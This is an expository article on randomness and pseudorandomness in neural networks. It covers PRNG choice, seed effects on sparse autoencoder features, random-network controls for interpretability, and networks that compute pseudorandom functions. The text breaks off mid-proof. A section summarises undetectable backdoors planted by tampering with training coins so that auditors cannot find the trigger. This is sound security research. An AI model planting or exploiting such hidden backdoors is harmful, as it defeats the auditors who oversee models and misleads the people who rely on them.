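# Pseudorandomness and Randomness Sources in the Interpretability and Security of Neural Networks

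## Randomness, pseudorandomness and where neural networks use them

A string of bits is pseudorandom when it is generated from a short random string but no efficient test can tell it apart from coin flips. Much of modern cryptography depends on such strings. Training neural networks, the functions behind most current artificial intelligence, requires many random numbers. Deterministic software generates nearly all of these numbers, so anyone who controls that software has some influence over the network. Neural networks are also flexible enough to compute pseudorandom objects themselves, or to contain them in their weights, where an inspector may have no practical way to notice them.

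### Networks, weights and training

A neural network consists of many simple units. The oldest kind, the perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With inputs $x$, weights $w$ and threshold $b$, the output is 1 exactly when $\langle w, x\rangle - b \ge 0$. Current networks mostly replace this step function with other nonlinear functions, and they arrange the units in layers, where each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A network's weights are all these multipliers and, usually, the thresholds.

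Stacked perceptrons can compute any Boolean function. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) relies on a more efficient version of this old result that converts a circuit of logic gates, each with a bounded number of inputs, into a perceptron network of the same depth. So a network can in principle compute whatever a cryptographer can write as a circuit, though ordinary training may never produce such a network.

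Training starts from random weights. The algorithm runs the network on a small batch of labelled examples, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats with the next batch. Goldwasser and colleagues model this process as a single randomised procedure that receives samples from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and returns a network $h$. The *random coins* of training are all the random bits the procedure uses, including those that set the initial weights. If the data, code and coins are fixed, training produces the same network each time, apart from rounding differences that parallel hardware can introduce.

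### Telling two distributions apart

Let $P$ and $Q$ be two distributions over strings, and let $A$ be a test that reads one string and answers 1 ("yes") or 0. The *distinguishing advantage* of $A$ is

$$\left|\Pr_{Z\sim P}[A(Z)=1]-\Pr_{Z\sim Q}[A(Z)=1]\right|.$$

Goldsmith (2015), in *Neural Networks as Pseudorandom Number Generators*, gives a very simple example. Let $P$ produce strings that begin with 1 and are otherwise random, let $Q$ produce fully random strings, and let the test output the first bit. The test outputs 1 every time on $P$ and half the time on $Q$, so its advantage is 1/2.

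The *statistical distance* between $P$ and $Q$ (also called total variation distance) is the largest advantage any test can have, however much computation it uses. It equals $\frac12\sum_z |P(z)-Q(z)|$. In Goldsmith's example it is exactly 1/2, so no other test could have done better.

*Computational indistinguishability* restricts the tests from unlimited ones to those that run in polynomial time. It applies to two families of distributions, with one pair $P_n$ and $Q_n$ for each value of a security parameter $n$, which one can think of as the length of the secret. The families are indistinguishable if every probabilistic polynomial-time test has negligible advantage, meaning an advantage that eventually drops below $1/n^k$ for every $k$. The threshold is this strict because someone who can draw fresh samples and run a test with advantage $1/n^3$ polynomially many times can push the advantage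 close to 1, whereas a negligible advantage stays negligible. The definition is also asymptotic, so it does not settle whether 128 bits of secret are enough. In practice people choose $n$ so that the best known attack is far from feasible.

### Long strings and large functions from a short secret

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given $f(x)$ for a random $x$, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding an $x'$ with $f(x')=f(x)$. A *pseudorandom generator* is a deterministic, efficient algorithm $G$ that stretches a random $n$-bit seed into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from a random one.

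A *pseudorandom function* is a family of functions $F_s$, one for each secret key $s$. Anyone with the key can evaluate $F_s$ quickly. An observer without the key cannot efficiently tell it from a function whose every value came from fresh coin flips, even if they choose each input based on the earlier answers. Bogdanov and Rosen's survey *Pseudorandom Functions* opens with a boast by Alan Turing that captured the idea decades before it was formally defined. Turing had written a small program on a Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to untried values.

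Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali defined pseudorandom functions in 1984 and constructed them from a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed. Evaluating $F_s$ on a $k$-bit input starts with the key $s$. Each round applies the generator to the current value and keeps the left half of the output if the next input bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. The value after $k$ rounds is the function's output. The key thus defines a table of $2^k$ entries without the table having to be written out. Later work built pseudorandom generators from one-way functions. Together, these results yield the theorem, stated at the start of Bogdanov and Rosen's survey, that pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do.

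A counting argument shows how far such objects are from random in the statistical sense. Suppose $G$ stretches $n$ bits to $2n$. It can reach at most $2^n$ of the $2^{2n}$ possible strings. The test "does some seed produce this string?" accepts every output of $G$ and accepts a random string with probability at most $2^{-n}$, so the statistical distance is at least $1-2^{-n}$, close to the maximum of 1. However, the obvious way to run this test is to try all $2^n$ seeds, which takes exponential time. Structure of this kind is *computationally hidden*, meaning that an unlimited search would find it but no efficient test does. Structure is *statistically hidden* when the statistical distance is negligible, in which case no amount of computing would help.

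Computational hiding requires that P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. If they were equal, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly, so searching for the seed would be easy and no pseudorandom generator could exist. Hiding also requires the key to stay secret. Bogdanov and Rosen stress that the definition of a pseudorandom function makes no sense once the distinguisher has the key, because the distinguisher could then compute $F_s$ and compare. This condition may fail for neural networks, because an inspector may have every weight, and any secret the network uses may be among them.

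### A small generator that fails, and what a secure one promises

A *pseudorandom number generator*, or PRNG, is software that supplies random numbers to programs. It starts from an initial value, the *seed*, and repeatedly applies a fixed rule to produce a sequence. Despite the name, the output of most PRNGs doesn't meet the cryptographic definition of pseudorandomness.

The rule $x \to 5x+3 \bmod 16$, started from the seed 1, produces 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 before returning to 1. Every number from 0 to 15 appears exactly once per cycle, so a test that only counts frequencies over the cycle would detect no flaw. But $5x$ is odd exactly when $x$ is odd, and adding 3 flips the parity, so the lowest bit always alternates. A test that reads the lowest bit of eight successive outputs and accepts if the bits alternate will therefore always accept this generator. Only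 two of the 256 eight-bit strings alternate, so the test accepts random bits with probability 2/256 = 1/128. Its advantage is 127/128, and since a random seed makes the two alternating strings equally likely, that is also the full statistical distance for these eight bits.

The top bit looks more irregular. Over the same cycle it runs 0111011110001000, but the second half is the first half with every bit flipped. Practical generators of this type, called linear congruential generators, use a far larger modulus and often discard the low bits. Goldsmith notes that most C libraries used one for their standard random function, even though cryptographers had shown that such generators are not pseudorandom in the theoretical sense.

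Passing a battery of statistical tests is weak evidence that a generator is unpredictable. Goldsmith built random number generators out of small recurrent networks of threshold units. Thirty-seven of them, each with 75 neurons combining three shift registers, passed all ten tests in SmallCrush, the lightest battery of a standard test suite. But each one's output satisfies a linear recurrence of length 65, so an observer who records 130 consecutive bits can work out every later bit with elementary algebra.

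A *cryptographically secure* generator, or CSPRNG, aims for the stronger property that no polynomial-time test, including those not yet invented, has more than a negligible advantage against it. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) describes the usual design. The operating system collects physical noise, such as the timing of interrupts or keystrokes, into a pool, then uses bits from the pool to seed a cipher or hash function that generates the output. The generator is secure only if the cipher or hash function is sound and the seed is secret and hard to guess. Anyone who has the seed can recompute the whole sequence, whichever algorithm produced it.

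Machine-learning software mostly does not use CSPRNGs. PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building neural networks, uses a PRNG called the Mersenne Twister on CPUs and one called Philox on GPUs. TensorFlow also defaults to Philox. JAX defaults to a related PRNG, ThreeFry, and requires the user to supply a seed. These choices are reasonable for speed and exact reproducibility, but Prabhu and colleagues also found libraries with guessable default seeds.

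### Where the random numbers go

Prabhu and colleagues went through the machine-learning pipeline and recorded what each step draws at random and what it needs from the draw. Their inventory, shortened and with the sampling of outputs added:

| Use | What the random numbers decide | What the step needs from them |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The starting value of every weight | Different values for different units, at a suitable scale |
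| Data splits and batch order | Which examples serve for training or testing, and which ones each update uses | Uniform draws, so that a batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient |
| Augmentation | How to crop, flip, recolour or blur a training image | Uniform parameters |
| Dropout | Which unit outputs to switch off during a training step | No dependence on the class of the example |
| Privacy noise | Noise added to gradients or to updates | The right distribution, and unpredictability |
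| Certification noise | Noise added to copies of an input | The distribution that the certificate assumes |
| Output sampling | Which of the likely next words a language model emits | Agreement with the model's own probabilities |

Initial weights are randomized to break the symmetry between units. Two units with the same connections and identical initial weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and one is redundant. Almost any generator will prevent this, provided no adversary chooses its output. One common method draws each weight from a normal distribution with variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer.

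Privacy noise makes a much harsher demand. *Differential privacy* is a guarantee that a computation reveals little about any single record. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one element, and any set $S$ of possible outputs of the algorithm $M$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

This condition limits how well an observer can statistically distinguish the two output distributions. With $\varepsilon=0$, it requires the distance between them to be at most $\delta$. It covers observers with unlimited computing power, so noise stretched from a short seed cannot in general satisfy it exactly, because such an observer could try every seed and subtract the noise. A CSPRNG can offer the nearest computational substitute, which is protection against efficient observers. Prabhu and colleagues accordingly list a CSPRNG as a requirement for differential privacy,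 both for the noise and for the random selection of batches in private training, but not for any other part of the pipeline.

*Randomized smoothing* certifies how far an adversary could alter an input without changing the classifier's answer. It runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input and calculates this distance from the share of copies that receive the most common label. The calculation assumes that the noise is Gaussian. If the noise has another distribution, the certificate may be false even though the classifier is unchanged.

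### Backdoors and their auditors

A *backdoor* is a hidden way to change a model's output. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm delivers an accurate classifier, then secretly sells applicants a way to get their loans approved by changing a few insignificant digits of the amount requested.

Formally, a backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms. The first replaces honest training and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a *backdoor key*. The second takes an input $x$ and the key and returns an input $x'$, within a fixed distance $\gamma$ of $x$, that the classifier gives the opposite label, so $\tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x)$, where the labels are $+1$ and $-1$. The altered input $x'$ is the *trigger*, and the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger is the *trigger condition*.

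Nothing so far requires secrecy. That comes from a comparison between the networks that the dishonest procedure returns and those that honest training returns on the same kind of data. The backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient auditor can tell the two apart by submitting inputs and reading outputs, and *white-box undetectable* if no efficient auditor can do so even with the full list of weights and connections. "Cannot tell" has the meaning defined above, negligible advantage for every polynomial-time test. White-box undetectability is the stronger property, since an auditor who holds the weights can always run the network and ask it questions. (Elsewhere in the security literature the same two words often describe the attacker's access to the model. Here they describe the auditor's.)

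With either kind of undetectability, the bank can't find the backdoor by checking accuracy. If the honest classifier is accurate, so is the backdoored one, because otherwise an accuracy check on held-out data would be an efficient way to tell them apart. Triggers must be vanishingly rare among ordinary inputs for the same reason, so spot checks on real applications will almost surely never hit one.

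These definitions raise two separate questions. The first is what follows if a network contains or computes something pseudorandom. Anyone trying to explain or audit the network is then in the position of the distinguisher, and no feasible analysis may be able to find structure that certainly exists. The second is what follows if the random numbers fed to a network are weak, or if an adversary chose them. The cause may then be an ordinary library or a guessable seed, and replacing the generator may fix the problem. Both questions can arise in a single attack. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a trainer who runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, tampers only with the random coins, and still leaves a backdoor in the weights.

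## Whether the generator or the seed changes what a model learns

Nearly everyone who trains a neural network uses random numbers from a PRNG. If the generator is cryptographically secure, true random bits would not have produced a different model, at least on average. Training a model and then measuring it is an efficient test of the generator, and a secure generator must, by definition, pass such tests.

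### Training as a test of the generator

Fix the data and the training algorithm, and write $\mathrm{Train}(r)$ for the network that the algorithm returns when its random coins are $r$. Let $M$ be a measurement that takes a network and answers yes or no in polynomial time, for example "is its accuracy on these held-out examples above 97%?". Suppose $M$ answers yes with probability $p$ when $r$ is truly random, and with probability $p'$ when $r=G(s)$ for a generator $G$ and a random secret seed $s$. Now define a test of bit strings by

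$$A(z)=M(\mathrm{Train}(z)).$$

This test trains a network with the string $z$ as its coins and then measures the result. Both steps take polynomial time, so $A$ is an efficient test, and its distinguishing advantage is exactly $|p-p'|$. If $|p-p'|$ were more than negligible, $A$ would break the generator. (Strictly, $A$ also needs the training data. Cryptographers usually allow a test to carry a fixed string like this with it.)

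$M$ can be almost anything, including a complete interpretability study that trains more networks. Replacing 97% with other thresholds shows that the whole distribution of accuracies, including its mean and spread, stays the same up to a negligible error. The step that turns raw integers into Gaussian weights needs no separate treatment, because it is part of $\mathrm{Train}$. Prabhu and colleagues describe one such step, the Box–Muller transform, which computes $\sqrt{-2\ln u_0}\,\cos(2\pi u_1)$ from two uniform numbers. If a library implements this formula incorrectly, the weights will be wrong even with truly random bits.

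The size of modern training runs isn't a problem either. A run of $10^{26}$ operations is about $2^{86}$ operations. If the generator has a 128-bit seed and no attack on it beats guessing seeds, a test that uses that many operations has an advantage of about $2^{86-128}=2^{-42}$, or one in four trillion, in distinguishing the generator's output from true randomness.

The argument applies to averages over seeds, so it gives no guarantee about a particular seed such as 42. One terrible seed among $2^{128}$ changes the average by at most $2^{-128}$, but a researcher who happens to use that seed still gets a terrible model. The argument also assumes that nobody chose the data, the algorithm or the measurement with the seed in view. It doesn't cover someone who tries seeds until the result looks good, or an adversary who chooses the random bits (see "Backdoors hidden in random weights"). Finally,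 the property must be efficiently measurable. Determining whether any input makes the network fail badly may take an exponential search, so the argument does not exclude a difference in that property.

The largest gap in practice is that most libraries don't use a secure generator. *Statistical Quality and Reproducibility of Pseudorandom Number Generators in Machine Learning technologies* (2025) reports that the Mersenne Twister, PyTorch's CPU default, fails both linear-complexity tests in BigCrush, a demanding test battery, on every stream. These tests look for a short linear recurrence that reproduces the bits, the same weakness that Goldsmith's small networks had. NumPy's default, PCG, has no security guarantee either, and *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) rules it out for cryptography because its output is predictable. Efficient tests can therefore distinguish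 these generators from true randomness, but this doesn't establish that training is sensitive to the difference. There is no obvious reason why gradient descent should respond to a linear relation between thousands of bits, but no theorem excludes it.

### What comparisons of generators can detect

Antunes (2025), in *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results*, ran the same training programs with seven PRNGs, 30 times each, with fixed but distinct seeds. The PRNGs were three linear congruential generators of increasing quality, the Mersenne Twister, PCG, Philox and the C library's standard function. The worst generator failed 125 of the 144 tests in Crush, the battery one step below BigCrush.

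That generator multiplies by 65539 modulo $2^{31}$, a rule once in wide use under the name RANDU. Since $65539=2^{16}+3$, its square is $2^{32}+6\cdot 2^{16}+9$, which equals $6\cdot 65539-9$ modulo $2^{31}$. Successive outputs therefore always satisfy

$$x_{n+2}=6x_{n+1}-9x_n \bmod 2^{31},$$

and triples of outputs, plotted as points in a cube, all lie on 15 planes. Weights filled in order from this sequence have the same relation running through them.

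On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a NumPy program reached about 97.4 to 97.5% accuracy with the better generators and 94.42% with RANDU. The choice of generator explained 84% of the variance between runs, nearly all of it due to RANDU. A separate C++ program for the same task showed no significant difference between generators ($p=0.144$), with average accuracies between 79.47% and 86.68%. In CartPole, an agent learns to balance a pole on a cart for a reward of up to 500. The average reward was 9.37 with RANDU, about 72 with the other two congruential generators, and between 285 and 328 with the remaining four.

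Antunes concludes that above some threshold of statistical quality, the generator hardly matters for most workloads. This is probably right, but the experiments are too small to establish it precisely. With 30 runs per generator, a comparison of two generators has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 times the standard deviation between runs. After correction for all 21 pairs, the difference has to be about one standard deviation to have the same chance of being detected. The C++ program's reported statistics imply a standard deviation of at least nine points, so that experiment could easily have missed the three-point loss found with the NumPy program.

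The CartPole results are harder to interpret. The best congruential generator fails only seven BigCrush tests and the Mersenne Twister fails two, yet agents using the congruential generator scored about a quarter as much. Antunes attributes this gap to statistical quality, but he did not trace the cause, and a fault in how the program seeds or scales the congruential generators would produce the same pattern.

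Some researchers have tried quantum hardware, which produces physically random bits. Bird, Ekárt and Faria (2019), in *On the Effects of Pseudo and Quantum Random Number Generators*, trained 50 dense networks per dataset, half with initial weights from a PRNG and half with weights from a quantum source. According to Antunes, the quantum weights sometimes did better, by 2.82% on a task with brain recordings, but the differences were often small and depended on the dataset. He also cites a study of dropout by Koivu and colleagues, in which true randomness helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Chance would produce effects that change direction between datasets, and a comparison with 25 networks per group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

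Antunes tested no CSPRNG, but for CSPRNGs the reduction is much stronger evidence than such an experiment could be. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, detecting a shift of 0.01 points would take about 1,600 runs per generator. The reduction already rules out that shift unless the generator is broken.

A generator can be useful even if it isn't designed to look random. Sobol' sequences are *quasirandom*, meaning they fill space more evenly than independent draws would, so a simple test for evenness distinguishes them from random ones. *On Using Quasirandom Sequences in Machine Learning for Model Weight Initialization* (2024) reports that they work well as initial weights. One of its experiments used five generators to initialize the hidden layer of a small MNIST network, with 100 repeats each to measure the variance. So being distinguishable from random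 bits is not in itself a defect for training, though it removes the guarantee that training will behave as it would with random bits.

### The same generator with different seeds

Results would vary between training runs even with a perfect source of randomness. Picard scanned up to 10,000 seeds for image classifiers and found, as Antunes summarises, that accuracy mostly varied little but that a few seeds did far better or worse than average. Such outliers don't require a flaw in the generator, since the best of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, almost four standard deviations above the mean. A paper that compares its own best seed with a rival's typical seed can therefore show an improvement where none exists.

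Explanations of a model can change with the seed more than its accuracy does, and the best-studied example is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a small network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model in order to split them into interpretable parts. It maps an activation vector $h\in\mathbb{R}^d$ to a much longer vector $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and reconstructs $h$ from it:

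$$z=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*, or feature. Its column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction, and researchers interpret the latent by looking at the text that activates it. One latent may respond to percent signs, another to adverbs of frequency. If SAEs uncovered the features a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features.

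Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reported that their SAE training was robust to a change between two seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got a very different result. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens (word fragments) in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

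Two SAEs can hold the same features in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose looked for the one-to-one matching that maximises average cosine similarity. They computed one matching for the encoder vectors and another for the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, and larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

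Latents that recur in more SAEs are easier to interpret on average, but many unmatched latents are interpretable too. One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description could predict where the latent was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a much vaguer description. An auditor who trained only the other SAE would have missed this feature.

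A better generator would not fix this. Training two SAEs and counting their shared latents is an efficient computation, so by the reduction, true random bits would give the same average overlap as a secure generator.

### Lost features or different axes

When a feature does not reappear in a new SAE, the new SAE may lack it or may represent the same region of activation space with different axes. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to distinguish these cases. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction whose similarity to that feature's was at least 0.7. They called a feature *stable* if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and *unstable* if it reappeared in at most 5%. With 95 comparisons, the standard error of each rate is at most about five percentage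 points.

The average feature reappeared about 75% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42% above because the model and the matching rule differ. About half the features were stable and a tenth were unstable. Unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to surface forms such as substrings or punctuation. Removing them barely changed the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to offset their lower firing rate.

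As a group, the unstable features occupied a lower-dimensional subspace than the stable ones, and this subspace was similar across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by generating synthetic vectors from 100 known features, 80 in general position and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions describe a plane about equally well, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns. The experiment shows that this mechanism is enough to make features unstable, but some unstable features in real models may have another cause.

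How much the seed matters depends a lot on how the SAE enforces sparsity:

| SAE type in Gerasimov and colleagues | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK, which sets the limit per batch | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
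| HierarchicalTopK, which trains for several $k$ at once | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU, which learns a threshold per latent | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Paulo and Belrose note that the earlier studies with high agreement used ReLU SAEs with fewer latents, which partly explains the agreement. They also found more overlap for such SAEs in their own experiments. But ReLU SAEs, though more stable, reconstruct the activations less well.

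With more training data, the unstable fraction in the main TopK setting fell at first and then levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations from Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million. At 5 million, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features matched strictly. At 50 million, 29% matched. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

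Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data must converge to the same features as one trained on all of it. The theorem requires that the two runs share an objective, that the measured loss converges to the true loss, that training reaches the optimum, and that every optimum contains the same features up to their order. The last two conditions are the doubtful ones. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE loss, which would mean that training doesn't reach a common optimum. Features confined to a plane would violate the last condition, and then neither more data nor a better optimiser would make the seeds agree.

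### Running the method on random weights

A different control keeps the interpretability method but replaces the model with one that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models, on the same models at initialisation, and on versions with weights redrawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Some of the redrawn versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. Another control gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so no token had a consistent representation.

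For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents, and Heap and colleagues scored how well each description predicted which tokens activated its latent. On the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised weights overlapped, while the control with inconsistent tokens scored near chance. On the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones.

When the score is used as a test to distinguish trained networks from random ones, its distinguishing advantage on the largest model is close to zero. Measuring how well the networks predict text separates them at once, so they are not indistinguishable in the cryptographic sense. The score doesn't measure what training adds. A high score is therefore not evidence that the SAE has found learned computation, because it would have been about as high without any learning.

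The descriptions may still be true. A random network passes on information about its input, so a latent described as firing on percent signs may do exactly that. Heap and colleagues sketch how a random network could preserve this information. If an activation is a sparse combination of features plus noise, $x=Dz+\epsilon$, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z+W\epsilon$, which combines the same sparse $z$ with new directions. Language is already sparse in this way, since most concepts are absent from most sentences. Their toy experiments suggest that random networks may even increase the apparent sparsity, but they don't establish which effect is larger.

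Heap and colleagues also say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones. By one measure, the latents of later layers in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in randomised models stayed tied to one or a few. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues had found that SAEs extracted far more structure from trained chess models. Heap and colleagues suspect that chess differs because useful concepts such as a knight fork need not be rare in the data.

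Gerasimov and colleagues offer the most useful reply so far. They trained SAEs with several seeds on a trained GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised one. Many features reappeared across seeds with the trained model, but the stable set collapsed with the random model over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features still scored highly, so agreement across seeds can reveal a difference that description scores miss. However, the comparison covers only GPT-2, and a feature can be stable without contributing to the behaviour an auditor cares about.

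*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) instead keeps the trained model, Gemma-2-2B in the main experiments, and restricts parts of the SAE to random values. The results look damaging for SAEs because the restricted ones scored close to normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a given concept in a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model.

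However, the closest matches mostly come from a mild restriction that required each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A vector can meet this requirement and still have a similarity of about 0.6 with a direction that fits the data, which leaves a lot of room for learning in 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder completely, explained variance fell to 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the normal SAE, and editing scores fell to 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74. Only the concept-finding score was the same for both, at 0.70. That score is therefore very little help in judging whether an SAE has learned good directions, while reconstruction and editing scores are still somewhat informative. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict against SAEs.

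*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such controls routine. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish because the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper proposes running the full method on many randomised copies of the network and reporting a finding only if the trained network's score stands out from theirs. With 19 randomised copies, the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/20. As a control, redrawing all the weights tests whether training mattered at all, redrawing a single block tests whether the finding depends on what that block learned, and using a partly trained checkpoint tests whether the finding appeared late in training.

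*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that comparison with a random network is still a weak test. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well, and all of them may outperform the random network. The paper suggests testing the trained network further, mainly through targeted interventions on its internal activations for which the competing explanations predict different outcomes.

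## Networks that compute pseudorandom functions

Controls and interventions help researchers choose between explanations only if at least one explanation predicts the network well. If a network computes a pseudorandom function, no efficient method can find such an explanation by studying the network's outputs.

### A tree of seeds

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions*, built such functions by applying a length-doubling generator $G$ once per input bit and keeping one half of each result. The rounds trace a path down a binary tree that has the key $s$ at its root. A node with value $v$ has two children, whose values $G_0(v)$ and $G_1(v)$ are the left and right halves of $G(v)$. For the input 010, the path ends at

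$$F_s(010)=G_0(G_1(G_0(s))).$$

We can prove that the outputs look random by replacing the values in the tree with truly random ones, one level at a time. The key is random and secret, so an observer who could tell the root's two children from $2n$ random bits would have broken $G$. After the replacement, both children are random secret seeds, so the same step works for their children, and so on down to the leaves. Every leaf then holds an independent random string, which makes the resulting function truly random.

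The tree has far too many nodes to replace them all, but an observer who asks $q$ questions visits at most $q$ on each level. Bogdanov and Rosen show that if each replacement adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the observer's advantage, the total for $k$-bit inputs is at most $kq\varepsilon$. With $k=128$, $q=2^{40}$ and $\varepsilon=2^{-100}$, the bound is $2^{-53}$.

A circuit for $G$ gives a circuit for $F_s$, and therefore a network of perceptrons. However, the calls to $G$ must happen one after another, so the network gets deeper as the input gets longer.

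### Constant depth is enough

Naor and Reingold, in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, removed the dependence on input length by choosing a generator whose rounds collapse into one formula. Take a large prime $p$ and a number $g$ whose powers modulo $p$ repeat with a large prime period $r$. For a secret exponent $a$, the generator maps $g^b$ to the pair $(g^b, g^{ab})$. Its left half just repeats the seed, which is harmless because the parent node never appears in the output. Going down the tree, an input bit of 0 leaves the value alone, and a 1 at level $i$ multiplies the exponent by a secret number $a_i$. The whole path therefore reduces to

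$$F(x)=g^{\,a_0\,a_1^{x_1}a_2^{x_2}\cdots a_k^{x_k}} \bmod p.$$

As a toy example, let $p=23$ and $g=2$, whose powers repeat with period 11, and let the key be $(a_0,a_1,a_2,a_3)=(3,2,5,7)$. The input 101 selects $a_1$ and $a_3$, so the exponent is $3\cdot2\cdot7=42$, which is 9 modulo 11. The output is $2^9=512$, which is 6 modulo 23. The input 111 gives the exponent 210, which is 1 modulo 11, so the output is 2.

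Computing $F(x)$ takes two long products, one of the selected secrets modulo $r$ and one of the precomputed powers $g, g^2, g^4,\dots$ that the binary digits of the exponent select. Threshold circuits of constant depth, a class called $\mathrm{TC}^0$, can multiply a long list of numbers using a number of gates polynomial in the length of the list. Since a threshold gate is a perceptron, small neural networks of constant depth can compute $F$.

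The proof assumes that the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, meaning that no efficient test given $g^a$ and $g^b$ for random $a$ and $b$ can tell $g^{ab}$ from $g^c$ for an unrelated random $c$. Naor and Reingold also give a version based on the hardness of factoring. The best classical attack on the Diffie–Hellman problem that Bogdanov and Rosen cite takes time around $2^{n^{1/3}}$ for $n$-bit numbers, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A large quantum computer would break both assumptions.

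A construction by Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen avoids this weakness, as far as anyone knows. It multiplies a secret vector by the secret matrices that the input bits select, then rounds the result. Its security rests on the *learning with errors* assumption, that random linear equations modulo some number look like noise when a small random error is added to each. The construction also fits into constant depth. For a network of practical size, a standard cipher such as AES may be the better choice. AES has no security proof from such an assumption, but researchers have attacked it for years without finding a significant weakness.

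A single perceptron is too simple to be pseudorandom, because efficient algorithms can learn it from random examples. Goldsmith also presents a proof, joint with Chvátal and Yang, that a recurrent network of threshold units can't be a pseudorandom generator if all its units are visible. An observer can record $m$ steps and use linear programming to check whether any weights fit them. Some weights always fit the network's output, but random bits rarely fit. Each unit's next state is a threshold function of the $n$ current states, and there are at most $2^{n^2}$ such functions, so random bits fit with probability at most $2^{n^2-m}$, which is tiny once $m$ is well above $n^2$. The test doesn't work if some units are hidden, because the observer can't see all the inputs to each unit.

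### Why predicting such a network would break it

Suppose a procedure $L$ puts $q$ questions to a function with one-bit outputs, then receives a random new input $x$ and predicts the function's value there. Suppose also that on $F_s$, for a random key $s$, the prediction is right with probability $\frac12+\gamma$. Turn $L$ into a distinguisher as follows:

1. Run $L$ and answer its questions with the unknown function.
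2. Draw a random input $x$ that $L$ has not asked about, and let $L$ predict the value.
3. Ask for the true value, and answer "yes" if the prediction was right.

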